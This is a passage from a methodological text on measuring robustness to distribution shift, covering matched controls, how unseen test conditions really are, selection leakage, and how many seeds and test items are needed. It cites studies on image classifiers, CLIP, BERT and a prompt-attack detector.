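The gain under stress and the loss under nominal conditions are both measured against the control model f₀, so a badly chosen control distorts both. Jin and colleagues' results with reinforcement learning show how large the error can be. A policy that had only copied demonstrations succeeded in 5.6% of real-world trials. Further training by reinforcement learning raised that rate to 33.4% when the simulator was plain and 42.8% when it was randomised. Randomisation therefore added 9.4 points, but with the demonstration-only policy as the control, its effect would appear to be about 37 points.

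Besides the training method, four things have to match.

**Starting point.** Both models begin from the same pretrained weights. If they start from scratch, they should use the same set of seeds.

**Number of examples.** Shifted examples should replace nominal ones, as in Jin and colleagues' 100 demonstrations per task. If they are added instead, the control needs the same number of extra nominal examples. When the shifted examples are altered copies of existing photographs, the control should train on the original photographs equally often, with the same ordinary cropping and flipping as the other model.

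**Number of updates.** Both models get the same number of training steps with the same batch size, but their computing time can still differ. Adversarial training with ten inner steps needs about eleven gradient calculations per update, and AugMix runs the network on three versions of each photograph. If the difference is large, a second control that gets equal computing time shows whether the extra computation could have been used better.

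**Tuning effort.** The new method and the control need the same number of tuning trials and the same rule for choosing among them. Suppose a team tries 20 settings of the new method and one of the control, all equally good, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above the control on average.

For agents, the source of the noise can also matter. NoisyAgent trains an 8-billion-parameter agent with disturbances written by Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, and the agent might learn something from the larger model's wording alone. A stricter control would train the same agent on user requests and tool results that Qwen2.5-72B had rewritten without making them vague, wrong or incomplete. If that agent improved as much as the noise-trained one, the noise would not be the reason for the gain.

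## Keeping the test conditions unseen

A matched control shows how much the shifted data helped on a given test. How far that result extends depends on how different the test conditions were from anything the model had been exposed to. The noise-trained ResNet-50 illustrates five levels of held-out test, from weakest to strongest. The gains are calculated from the accuracies given earlier.

| Level | What is new in the test | Example for a network trained on Gaussian noise | Gain in accuracy |
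|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Items only | New photographs, noise of the trained strength | 29 points, for levels 1 and 2 together |
| 2 | Severity | Weaker or stronger Gaussian noise | See level 1 |
| 3 | Shift type | Impulse noise | 33 points |
| 4 | Family of types | Defocus blur, altered contrast, fog | 8, 0 and −2 points |
| 5 | Source of the data | Photographs from a wildlife camera at night | ImageNet-C can't measure this |

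A gain on new items shows that the network didn't just memorise the noisy photographs it trained on, and supports using the network where noise of that kind and strength is expected. A gain at new severities supports using it when nobody knows how strong the noise will be. The 29 points mix both kinds of gain, because Rusak and colleagues trained the network at one noise strength and ImageNet-C has five.

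The gain on impulse noise suggests that the network copes with random pixel errors in general. A claim that it copes with degraded photographs in general would require gains across several other families of corruption, and the results for blur, contrast and fog don't show them.

A new real source is the closest test to actual use. The camera, the light and the framing all change together, so a gain supports the claim that matters most to a user, but we can't tell from it which change the network learned to handle. It isn't always the hardest test, because a new camera may add only a little grain, which is a natural version of a shift already seen in training. The other levels are therefore worth reporting too.

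All of this assumes that the test conditions really are new, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

### Similar changes under different names

Leaving a corruption out of the training list doesn't guarantee that the network never trains on anything like it. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures, using one simple transformation per network and no blurs, then tested them on pictures with motion blur. Networks trained on geometric changes, such as shifting the picture sideways, still did much better than an ordinary network, while networks trained on colour changes did not. The geometric changes helped because the training program overlaid several altered copies of each picture, as AugMix does, and overlaid copies of a shifted picture look blurred.

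To measure this kind of similarity, the researchers defined a distance between a training augmentation and a test corruption:

1. Take a network trained with only the usual cropping and flipping, and let h(x) be the output of its last hidden layer for picture x.
2. Describe any transformation t by the average change it makes to that output, f(t) = E_x[h(t(x)) − h(x)].
3. Average f(c) over many random samples c of the test corruption.
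4. Draw many random samples a of the training augmentation, and keep the distance from the nearest one:

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − E_c[f(c)]‖

They used 100 pictures, 100 samples of each corruption and 100,000 samples of each augmentation.

The important choice is to take the minimum in the last step. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero. A distance between the average augmentation and the average corruption would have grown steadily as that share fell, so it would have predicted the error badly. Networks can apparently learn a corruption from rare examples, so a few similar pictures in the training data are enough to make a shift partly seen.

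Mintun and colleagues then formed all 512 subsets of nine basic transformations and measured the distance from each subset to each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the counterpart of ImageNet-C for small pictures. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and test error was above 0.6 (a correlation of 1 would mean that augmenting with a closer subset always gave a lower error). Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies a lot between ordinary pictures.

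If similarity explains much of the success on ImageNet-C, the same methods should do worse on corruptions that look different. To check, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns and assembled many candidate sets from them, keeping only sets on which an ordinarily trained network made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. They chose the ten types that contributed most to these sets' distance from ImageNet-C to form ImageNet-C-bar, and made a CIFAR-10 version the same way. They fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

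These are the error rates of ResNet-50 networks, in per cent. The gains are reductions in error compared with ordinary training, in points.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new set | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
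| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method's gain was smaller on the new set, but by very different amounts. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the photograph, tied with AugMix on ImageNet-C, so those scores gave no reason to prefer either. On the new set, Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept three fifths. ANT, the adversarially learned noise that Rusak and colleagues proposed alongside plain noise training, kept about two fifths.

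The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10. AugMix's error rose from 11.1% on the old corruptions to 16.0% on the new ones, and Patch Gaussian's rose from 17.0% to 23.8%, while ordinary training stayed at 27%. Patch Gaussian had lower error than AutoAugment on the old corruptions but higher error on the new ones.

The ordinary network's error rate barely changed on the new set, which suggests that the set isn't simply harder. Results from five other networks, whose robustness doesn't rely mainly on augmentation, also suggest this. On the new set, one network's error rate was 1.1 points higher, one's was the same, and three networks' were 2 to 3.5 points lower.

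Some of the remaining gains depend on two corruptions. Without blue noise and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix would still have a lower error rate, at 54.3%.

The ordinary network isn't a matched control for the last three rows of the table, because other teams trained those networks with different settings. The distance measure can also mislead. Blue noise looks rather like impulse noise to a person, yet the measured distance was large. And Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints photographs in the styles of other pictures, lost ground even though it doesn't obviously resemble any of the old corruptions. Similarity is therefore only part of the explanation, but a large enough part that a claim about an unseen shift should include a check for it. By that standard, the 33-point gain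 on impulse noise probably belongs closer to the first two levels than its name suggests.

### Choosing a model on the stress set

A shift also stops being unseen when researchers use it to choose between models. Rusak and colleagues, for example, used fog and blur to choose their noise strength.

With data from several sources, there are two common ways to choose a model. Selection on the training sources holds out some items from each training source and picks the model that does best on them. Selection on the target picks the model that does best on the source that is supposed to be new. An invented example shows the difference. It has three candidate models, and the target items are split at random into two halves.

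| Model | Items set aside from training sources | Target, first half | Target, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 60% | 61% |
| B | 90% | 68% | 65% |
| C | 88% | 64% | 66% |

If the team selects on the training sources, it picks A, which scores 61% on the second half of the target. If it selects on the first half of the target, it picks B, which scores 68% on that half and 65% on the second. Reporting the 68% would therefore include 3 points of luck. Scoring B on the second half removes that luck, and B's 4-point lead over A there is real. But the team needed labelled target data to find that lead, so the target is no longer unseen.

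Both numbers can be useful if the report makes clear which is which. A hospital that can't label any of its own images should expect about 61%. One that can label a few hundred might choose B and get 65%.

Selecting a model on the training sources can fail badly, though, because results there may be a poor guide to performance on the target, as with the Camelyon17 tumour images. It is better to hold out one or more whole sources for choosing between models and a different one for the final test. The choice then at least depends on how well each model works on sources it was not trained on.

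In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) chose models only by their scores on the training sources. Their network passes each picture to several specialised parts and combines the answers. They tested it on four collections from DomainBed, a standard suite for this kind of experiment, leaving out one source at a time. Averaged over three seeds and all four collections, accuracy on the left-out sources was 66.2%, compared with 61.9% for ordinary training of the same base network.

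A study with a careful selection rule still needs a matched control. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the full method scored 90.9%, 4.7 points above ordinary training (86.2%). A network with the same specialised parts but none of the new training terms scored 89.1%, so most of the gain came from the architecture.

The rule also covers only the choices a program makes. Researchers make choices too, such as which parts of a method to keep, often after comparing versions on the same benchmark. If Nguyen and colleagues made such choices by comparing versions on PACS, the left-out sources influenced the method even though no picture from them was used in training. Readers can rarely tell from a published paper whether this happened.

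### Shifts already met in pretraining

An experimenter can control the fine-tuning data and the selection rule, but not the data a model was pretrained on. ImageNet-C was a fair test of unseen shifts when networks were trained only on ImageNet. Many current image models are trained on collections such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned pictures taken from the web with little filtering. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures.

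They therefore designed six distortions that should be rare on the web. One rebuilds a photograph out of small pictures of similar colour, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The others imitate a digital glitch, cover the photograph with geometric shapes, paste pieces of other pictures over it, or lighten and darken it in a checkerboard. The benchmark applies each distortion at five severities to ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, such as dog and boat, for a total of about 131,000 images.

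As evidence that these are less familiar, Li and colleagues report a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of about 70 between LAION and the new benchmark, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. FID compares the averages and the spread of image features in two collections. This evidence is limited, because networks can learn from examples too rare to have much effect on the FID. If only one picture in a thousand in LAION-400M were a photo mosaic, the dataset would still contain 400,000 mosaics.

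Li and colleagues also point to the low scores on the new benchmark. These are weaker evidence, because they chose the distortions partly for being difficult and set the highest severity so that either people or a standard network could do no better than guess.

The target-trained comparison described earlier helps separate the two explanations. A large network pretrained on LAION scored 99.8% on clear photographs and an average of 57.2% on the six distortions. Fine-tuning on more than 336,000 training images with these distortions raised the second score to 87.7%. For this network, about 30 points of the 43-point gap therefore came from unfamiliarity with the distortions, and about 12 points remained after training on them.

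The best models' results are encouraging. Li and colleagues had 19 people classify the same kinds of images in a laboratory, and the best model matched or beat the best person on most distortions. The models' training data may have included a few similar images, but that alone is unlikely to explain results this good.

### Similar pictures and similar styles

CLIP, discussed earlier under effective robustness, shows how much the answer depends on what counts as seen. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined its results on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of ImageNet's classes. They found that 3.1% of the drawings had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the drawings that had duplicates in its training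 data, but only 35% of those with nothing similar.

That difference could have another cause, since a drawing that appears all over the web may also be easy to recognise. To test whether close copies were responsible, the researchers found the picture in ImageNet's training set most similar to each test drawing, removed every LAION picture that was even closer to the drawing, and trained CLIP again from scratch. Removing 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. The trend for models trained on ImageNet predicts about 14% for a model with the same ordinary accuracy, so close copies explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

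But while the training data might no longer have contained a similar sketch of a dog, it still contained plenty of other sketches. In a 2024 follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, an overlapping team (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues) labelled thousands of pictures by hand and trained a program to separate natural photographs from renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and other graphics. They found that the 2023 dataset still contained at least 6.4% renditions, or about 12 million pictures, even after the removals for all six test sets.

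The team then assembled 57 million natural photographs and trained CLIP on those alone. It did noticeably worse on renditions. Its accuracy fell to a level similar to models trained only on ImageNet, according to Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*.

These results are consistent because the experiments tested different levels of novelty. The 2023 experiment tested new items under a seen shift, and it shows that CLIP can handle new drawings after seeing many others. The 2024 experiment removed the whole family of such images from the training data, and much of the apparent robustness disappeared. CLIP's high scores on sketches are real and useful to anyone who wants to classify sketches, but they are poor evidence that it would cope with a style it had never seen.

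Son and colleagues also scored how unusual one domain's images look compared with another's, and found that the domains within each standard benchmark clustered closely together. A test that leaves one of these domains out of training is therefore less demanding than it appears. They suggest that pretraining on similar data may partly explain this, but their comparison doesn't establish it.

Few teams can retrain a model like CLIP without a given shift in its training data, so Son and colleagues tried to make it forget the shift. They fine-tuned it to treat images from DomainNet, a collection in six styles, like random noise, while training it on ordinary captioned pictures to preserve its other abilities. A copy given only the ordinary training scored 67.0% on DomainNet's clip art and 57.2% on its sketches, while the model trained to forget scored 53.0% and 45.5%. Its average accuracy on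 33 other datasets was also lower, at 45.5% compared with 49.7%. The method therefore harms other abilities too, and a model that has forgotten a style may still differ from one that was never trained on it. Forgetting is a reasonable extra check, but it does not replace a clean training set.

A trained model and its control start from the same weights, so a gain under stress still counts even if pretraining included the test shift. But it would then be unclear whether the training taught the model to handle a new shift or helped it use something it had already learned. If nobody knows what the pretraining data contained, the accurate label for the shift is "unseen in fine-tuning, unknown in pretraining".

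### Leaving out one source at a time

When data come from several real sources, each source can in turn be left out of training and used for testing. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies this method to classifiers that detect malicious prompts sent to language models. Its 18 public datasets contain about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The main classifier is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, whose input is the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it processes a prompt.

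The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. It shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test. The test prompts are new, but they come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead trains on all the datasets except one:

LODO_i = Metric(f_{D∖D_i}, D_i)

Here D is the full collection, D_i is the dataset left out, and f_{D∖D_i} is the classifier trained on everything else. The procedure leaves out each dataset in turn. Fomin merged two datasets that used identical system prompts, because training on one would have shown the classifier the system prompts of the other. This left 17 rounds.

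He evaluates the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Official test sets from the same datasets | 0.997 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out, pooled | 0.912 |

The difference between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out is 0.084, or 8.4 points. The classifier puts 0.4% of the pairs in the wrong order under cross-validation and 8.8% under leave-one-dataset-out, which is 22 times as many. With classifiers built on three other language models, the difference between the two tests ranges from about 8 to 17 points.

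A likely explanation is that the classifier partly learns to recognise datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising that a prompt came from one of them is enough to classify it. A separate classifier reading the same internal activity identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time. This can't be the full explanation, because the loss in accuracy was also large on two of the four mixed datasets with official test sets. On one with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5% on its official test set and 69.1% when the dataset was left out of training. On another mixed dataset, the loss was only 1.2 points.

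The pooled AUC combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. That alone can lower the AUC, even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. Pooling is hard to avoid because a dataset with only one kind of prompt has no AUC of its own. But the accuracies on single datasets also fell, so pooling alone doesn't explain the drop.

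Fomin's comparison of four language models also has a small selection leak, because he chose which layer to read by its average accuracy on the left-out datasets. The choice hardly matters for Llama-3.1-8B, where the best layer had 82.3% accuracy and the default layer 81.8%. The leak inflates the left-out scores, so removing it would widen the gap he reports.

Nesting the procedure avoids this leak. For each dataset left out, one repeats the leave-one-out test among the other 16 to choose the settings, then trains on all 16 and tests once on the one left out. This takes 16 × 17 = 272 training runs for every setting compared, plus 17 final runs. That is feasible for a logistic regression, but not for a large network, where a fixed validation source is more realistic.

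If the datasets all resemble one another, testing on one left out of training will make the classifier look better than it will be in use. Fomin points out that a good score also doesn't show that the classifier would resist someone deliberately trying to evade it.

### A split to write down before training

Mintun and colleagues propose splitting shift types into training, validation and test sets, as with any other data. ImageNet-C has only 15 types, and many augmentation methods combine only about ten basic transformations, so researchers can easily fit a method to the benchmark by accident. The validation types must also differ enough from the test types. Mintun and colleagues note that the extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C for validation are too similar to the main ones.

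For a repeat of the ResNet-50 experiment, a team could commit to the following split:

| Use | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Training | Clear photographs, and Gaussian noise at the three middle strengths |
| Choosing between models | Set-aside clear photographs, and several types of blur |
| Test, new items | New photographs, Gaussian noise at the three middle strengths |
| Test, new severity | New photographs, Gaussian noise at the weakest and strongest levels |
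| Test, new type | Impulse noise |
| Test, new family | Fog, snow and compression |
| Test, new source | Photographs from a wildlife camera project |

Blur can't count as an unseen family here, because it helps to choose the model. The written plan should also settle these points:

1. List every transformation in the training program, including routine cropping and colour changes. A routine change of contrast makes altered contrast a seen shift. Mintun and colleagues switched off the usual colour changes in their ImageNet experiments.
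2. Measure the distance from the training transformations to each test type, or at least look at samples side by side, and move any close match to a weaker level.
3. Record what is known about the pretraining data, and mark each test condition as seen, probably unseen or unknown.
4. Check for duplicates between sources, and merge sources that share material or a method of collection.
5. Fix the number of candidate models and the rule for choosing one, and apply the same rule to the control.
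6. Run the chosen model and its control on the test conditions once, and report every level. If the team changes the model after seeing the results, those conditions become validation conditions, and the next claim needs new ones.

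## How many training runs and test items are needed

Even when the test conditions are truly unseen, a comparison between a trained model and its control can be wrong by chance. The test set is only a sample of possible items, and a different sample would give a different score. The same training program would also produce a different network from a different random seed. Some systems also behave differently from one attempt to the next. A language-model agent usually picks its words partly at random during decoding, and the floor under a robot is never exactly the same twice.

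### The size of each error

Suppose a team trains R models that differ only in seed, and gives each model k attempts at each of n items. Let p_i be the chance of success on item i, b the variance of p_i across items, and v the average of p_i(1 − p_i). A model's true accuracy is its accuracy on an unlimited supply of items, and s is the standard deviation of true accuracy across seeds.

| Source of error | Standard error of the average accuracy | What reduces it |
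|---|---|---|
| Choice of test items | √(b/n) | More items |
| Training seed | s/√R | More training runs |
| Decoding or environment | √(v/(nkR)) | More attempts, items or runs |

The total error is roughly the square root of the sum of the three squared errors. For a single model with one attempt per item, the item and attempt errors combine into the usual √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy, because b + v = a(1 − a).

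Evaluators often waste money by collecting more data of a kind that does little to reduce the standard error, such as repeated attempts at the same tasks. Suppose a single agent has a 90% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, so that the variance between tasks, b, is 0.16 and the variance within each task, v, is 0.09. One attempt at each of 100 tasks gives a standard error of 5 points. Four attempts at each task lower it only to 4.3 points, and further attempts at those tasks can't bring it below 4. Spreading the same 400 attempts over 400 different tasks would give a standard error of 2.5 points.

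### Why pairing items helps

Comparisons need fewer items than these errors suggest, provided both models face the same ones. Here is an invented result on 1,000 blurred photographs:

| | Control right | Control wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model right | 560 | 70 |
| Trained model wrong | 40 | 330 |

The trained model scores 63% and the control 60%. If they had faced separate sets of 1,000 photographs, the standard error of the 3-point difference would be 2.2 points, and the difference could easily be luck. But 890 of these photographs are ones that both models get right or both get wrong, so they can't favour either. Only the other 110 matter. Writing u for the share of items on which exactly one model is right and d for the difference in accuracy, the paired standard error is

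√((u − d²) / n)

which is 1.0 point here. McNemar's test uses the same idea. If the models were equally good, the 110 photographs would split like coin flips, and a split as uneven as 70 to 40 would occur less than 1% of the time.

The change in the robustness gap involves four scores, so it gains even more from pairing. For each photograph with a clear twin, calculate

d_i = (trained − control, on the blurred version) − (trained − control, on the clear version)

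with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of the d_i is the change in the gap, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. Suppose the two models each score 76% on the clear versions, and disagree there on 30 photographs, all different from the 110 above. The standard error is then 1.2 points. With four separate sets of photographs it would be 2.9 points, and matching the paired result would take six times as many photographs in each set.

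The same reasoning gives the number of items to collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level (an 80% power, in statistical terms), a paired test needs about 7.85 · u / d² items. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the power. With accuracies near 60% and disagreement on 11% of items, the requirements are roughly these:

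| True difference | Items, same for both models | Items for each model, separate sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 350 | 1,500 |
| 3 points | 960 | 4,200 |
| 2 points | 2,200 | 9,400 |
| 1 point | 8,600 | 38,000 |

Altered copies of one photograph don't count as separate items, because a photograph that is hard in one version tends to be hard in others. ImageNet-C contains 75 versions of each photograph, so an analyst should average over those versions and treat each photograph as one item.

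All this compares two particular networks. To compare two training methods, one also has to allow for the seeds. If the gap varies between runs with standard deviation s₀ for the control method and s₁ for the new one, and s_d is the standard deviation of the d_i averaged over runs, the standard error of the change in the gap is about

√( s_d²/n + (s₀² + s₁²)/R )

This is slightly conservative, because both terms include some of the chance variation from individual items. The two methods can have quite different spreads, so s₀ and s₁ are worth estimating separately.

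Pairing seeds as well as items, by giving both methods the same list of seeds, rarely helps in long training runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained pairs of networks from the same seed after multiplying one starting weight in one of them by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Changing the training method alters training far more than that, so two runs with the same seed but different methods are effectively unrelated.

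### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

The choice of random seed visibly affects published scores. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. On ImageNet, accuracy varied by about half a point across 50 seeds for each of three pretrained networks. Picard notes that computer-vision researchers widely accept differences of this size as progress, and suspects that much trial and error amounts to an unintended search for lucky seeds.

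A network that scores well because of a lucky seed might be better in general, or it might only suit the particular test pictures. Jordan tested this with 60,000 networks, trained for 64 passes each, by splitting the CIFAR-10 test set in half. The best network on one half was no better than average on the other, and the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by just 0.02 points. Choosing the best seed would therefore have gained almost nothing.

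The explanation is that retrained networks make nearly independent errors. Let ε_i be the share of runs that get item i wrong. If errors on different items are unrelated, test accuracy varies between runs with variance (1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i), even when all the networks are equally good. Whatever variance remains reflects real differences:

true variance = n/(n − 1) · [ observed variance − (1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i) ]

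The 64-pass networks had an observed standard deviation of 0.149 points, compared with the 0.145 expected if errors were independent. Subtracting the squares of these values and taking the square root gives a true standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

That reassuring result holds for nominal conditions. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks of the ResNet-18 type on ImageNet and applied the same formula to five test sets:

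| Test set | True standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 points |
| Second ImageNet test set | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

Scores vary almost eight times as much between seeds on sketches as on ordinary photographs, and this variation reflects real differences between the networks. A seed that scores well under one shift doesn't tend to score well under others. Scores on sketches and renditions were weakly related, probably because both sets contain many drawings. For every other pair of test sets, one score explained less than 1% of the variation in the other.

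The claim that training on a shift works means that stress accuracy rose and nominal accuracy did not fall by more than δ. Checking the nominal accuracy mostly requires enough test items, at least for stable training of this kind, while checking the stress accuracy also requires enough seeds.

Jordan says the cause of the extra variation is unknown but points to a theory about simple classifiers. In that theory, if a feature never occurs in the training data, training leaves its weights at their random starting values, which then affect the answer when the feature appears in a test.

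### Equal nominal scores, unequal stress scores

Seeds can matter far more than the quarter of a point seen on sketches. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary items. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on items that swapped the subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". The ordinary items contain too few such cases to penalise a model that answers "yes" whenever the words match, so training may or may not produce that habit.

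D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Many solutions do equally well on the training data and the nominal test, and which one a training run reaches depends on chance. The paper's stress tests revealed the problem in image classifiers, medical imaging and language processing. It is severe for the WILDS tumour images from a new hospital, where Koh and colleagues reported that ordinary training had an average accuracy of 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten seeds.

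Much less testing would be needed if seeds that do badly under shift could be identified from their behaviour under nominal conditions. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared the internal activity of networks, including the 100 BERT models, on ordinary items. Differences in that activity sometimes predicted differences in behaviour under shift, but in one group of tests none of their measures did better than chance.

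Sometimes training succeeds with some seeds and fails with others. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained image models to tell whether two shapes were identical, then tested them on other kinds of object. Their best model, a CLIP network fine-tuned on squiggles, was nearly perfect with most seeds but much worse with one of the five, and the second-best model did much worse with two. The paper reports medians, which such failures hardly affect, and mentions the bad seeds in a footnote.

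If one run in five fails, a team that does three runs has a 51% chance of seeing no failures. The team would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even five successes in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate of 45%. For results like these, the number of failed runs is more informative than a mean and standard deviation.

### An extreme case from certified robustness

Certified robustness has the largest spread in these studies. It is the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no small change to the pixels alters the network's answer. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. The networks' accuracy averaged 99.47% with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, while their certified robustness on 100 digits averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation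 of 28.9 points.

The choice of digits can't explain this, because all the networks were tested on the same 100, and chance differences on individual digits would produce a spread of at most 5 points. When Le and Cao split the digits into two halves, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, certified robustness varied by 5 to 12 points, and the correlation between halves was as low as 0.31.

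Some features of the experiment exaggerate the contrast with accuracy. The researchers stopped each run once its test accuracy reached a set threshold, which kept the accuracies close together. Certified robustness also falls steeply as the permitted change grows. On a scale where a pixel's full range is about 1, raising the permitted change from 0.006 to 0.008 cut average certified robustness from 81.6% to 22.3%, so small differences in how much change a network tolerates produce large differences in its score.

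Le and Cao compare their spread with 11 papers on certified robustness that claim improvements of 2 to 10 points and give no confidence intervals. The comparison is a fair reason to ask for intervals, but it doesn't show that the improvements are due to chance. The ten networks trained on digits used ordinary training methods, and methods designed to produce certificates may give more consistent results.

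### Three seeds on PACS

Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes of a network's weights. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Momentum uses one step size for all weights and carries over part of the previous step. These are the accuracies on PACS when the tested style was absent from training:

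| Optimiser | Seed 2021 | Seed 2022 | Seed 2023 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 81.20% | 87.06% | 85.69% | 84.65% | 3.07 points |
| Momentum | 86.47% | 86.47% | 87.74% | 86.89% | 0.73 points |

Momentum is ahead by 2.2 points on average. To see whether three runs are enough to establish that:

1. The standard error of the difference is √(0.73²/3 + 3.07²/3), or 1.8 points.
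2. The difference is therefore about 1.2 standard errors.
3. With so few runs, the standard deviations are themselves uncertain, so the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is too low. Welch's t-test, which allows for this and for unequal spreads, sets it at about 3.9.
4. The 95% interval for the difference is 2.2 ± 7.1, or from about −5 to +9 points.

The runs are consistent with a clear advantage for either momentum or Adam. Most of the difference comes from one bad Adam run, seed 2021, and without that seed it shrinks to 0.7 points. The evidence that Adam is less stable is also weak, because three runs with a standard deviation of 3.07 are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 1.6 to 19.

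Elsewhere, the same paper lists Adam at 83.94% on PACS with a spread of 0.88 points, and momentum at 87.03% with a spread of 0.65. If those figures also come from three runs each, momentum's lead would be well established, so the conclusion depends on which set of runs one reads. The paper's general case for momentum and similar optimisers doesn't depend on this table, because Naganuma and colleagues trained over 20,000 models and found those optimisers ahead on 10 of 12 tasks.

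### How many runs to plan for

The formula for runs resembles the one for items. If both methods vary with standard deviation s between seeds, the number of runs per method that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ is about

R = 2 · 7.85 · s² / Δ²

For a standard deviation of 3 points and a difference of 2 points, this gives 2 × 7.85 × 9 / 4, or about 36 runs per method, 72 in total. A difference of 1 point would take about 141 runs per method. Fewer runs are needed if only one method varies that much. With standard deviations of 0.73 for momentum and 3.07 for Adam, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 20 runs per method.

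Other tasks can need far fewer runs or far more. ResNet-18 networks vary by 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, so three runs per method are ample for detecting a 2-point difference. On the hospital task, where the variation is 6.4 points, detecting the same difference would take about 160 runs per method. A team therefore can't rely on the number of seeds customary for another task, and a small pilot on the stress conditions is the place to start.

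In the case that needs 36 runs, three runs would detect the 2-point difference only about one time in ten. The standard error would be about 2.4 points, so the measured difference would typically have to reach almost 7 points to be significant. A significant result would therefore typically overstate the true effect more than threefold. Adding test items would not help, because this error comes entirely from variation between seeds.

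### When only one or two runs are affordable

With large models, it is often feasible to do only one training run per method. A paired test on the items is still valid, but it supports a claim only about the two trained networks, such as "this trained model handles blur better than this control". That may be the claim that matters to a company that will deploy that very model, but it does not show that the method would work again in a new training run. Any interval should be labelled with what it covers, for example "95% interval over test items, one training run per method", because readers will otherwise take it as evidence about the method.

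With two runs per method, it is best to list every score, because a t-test would require a difference of 4.3 standard errors to reach significance and a standard deviation from two runs means very little.

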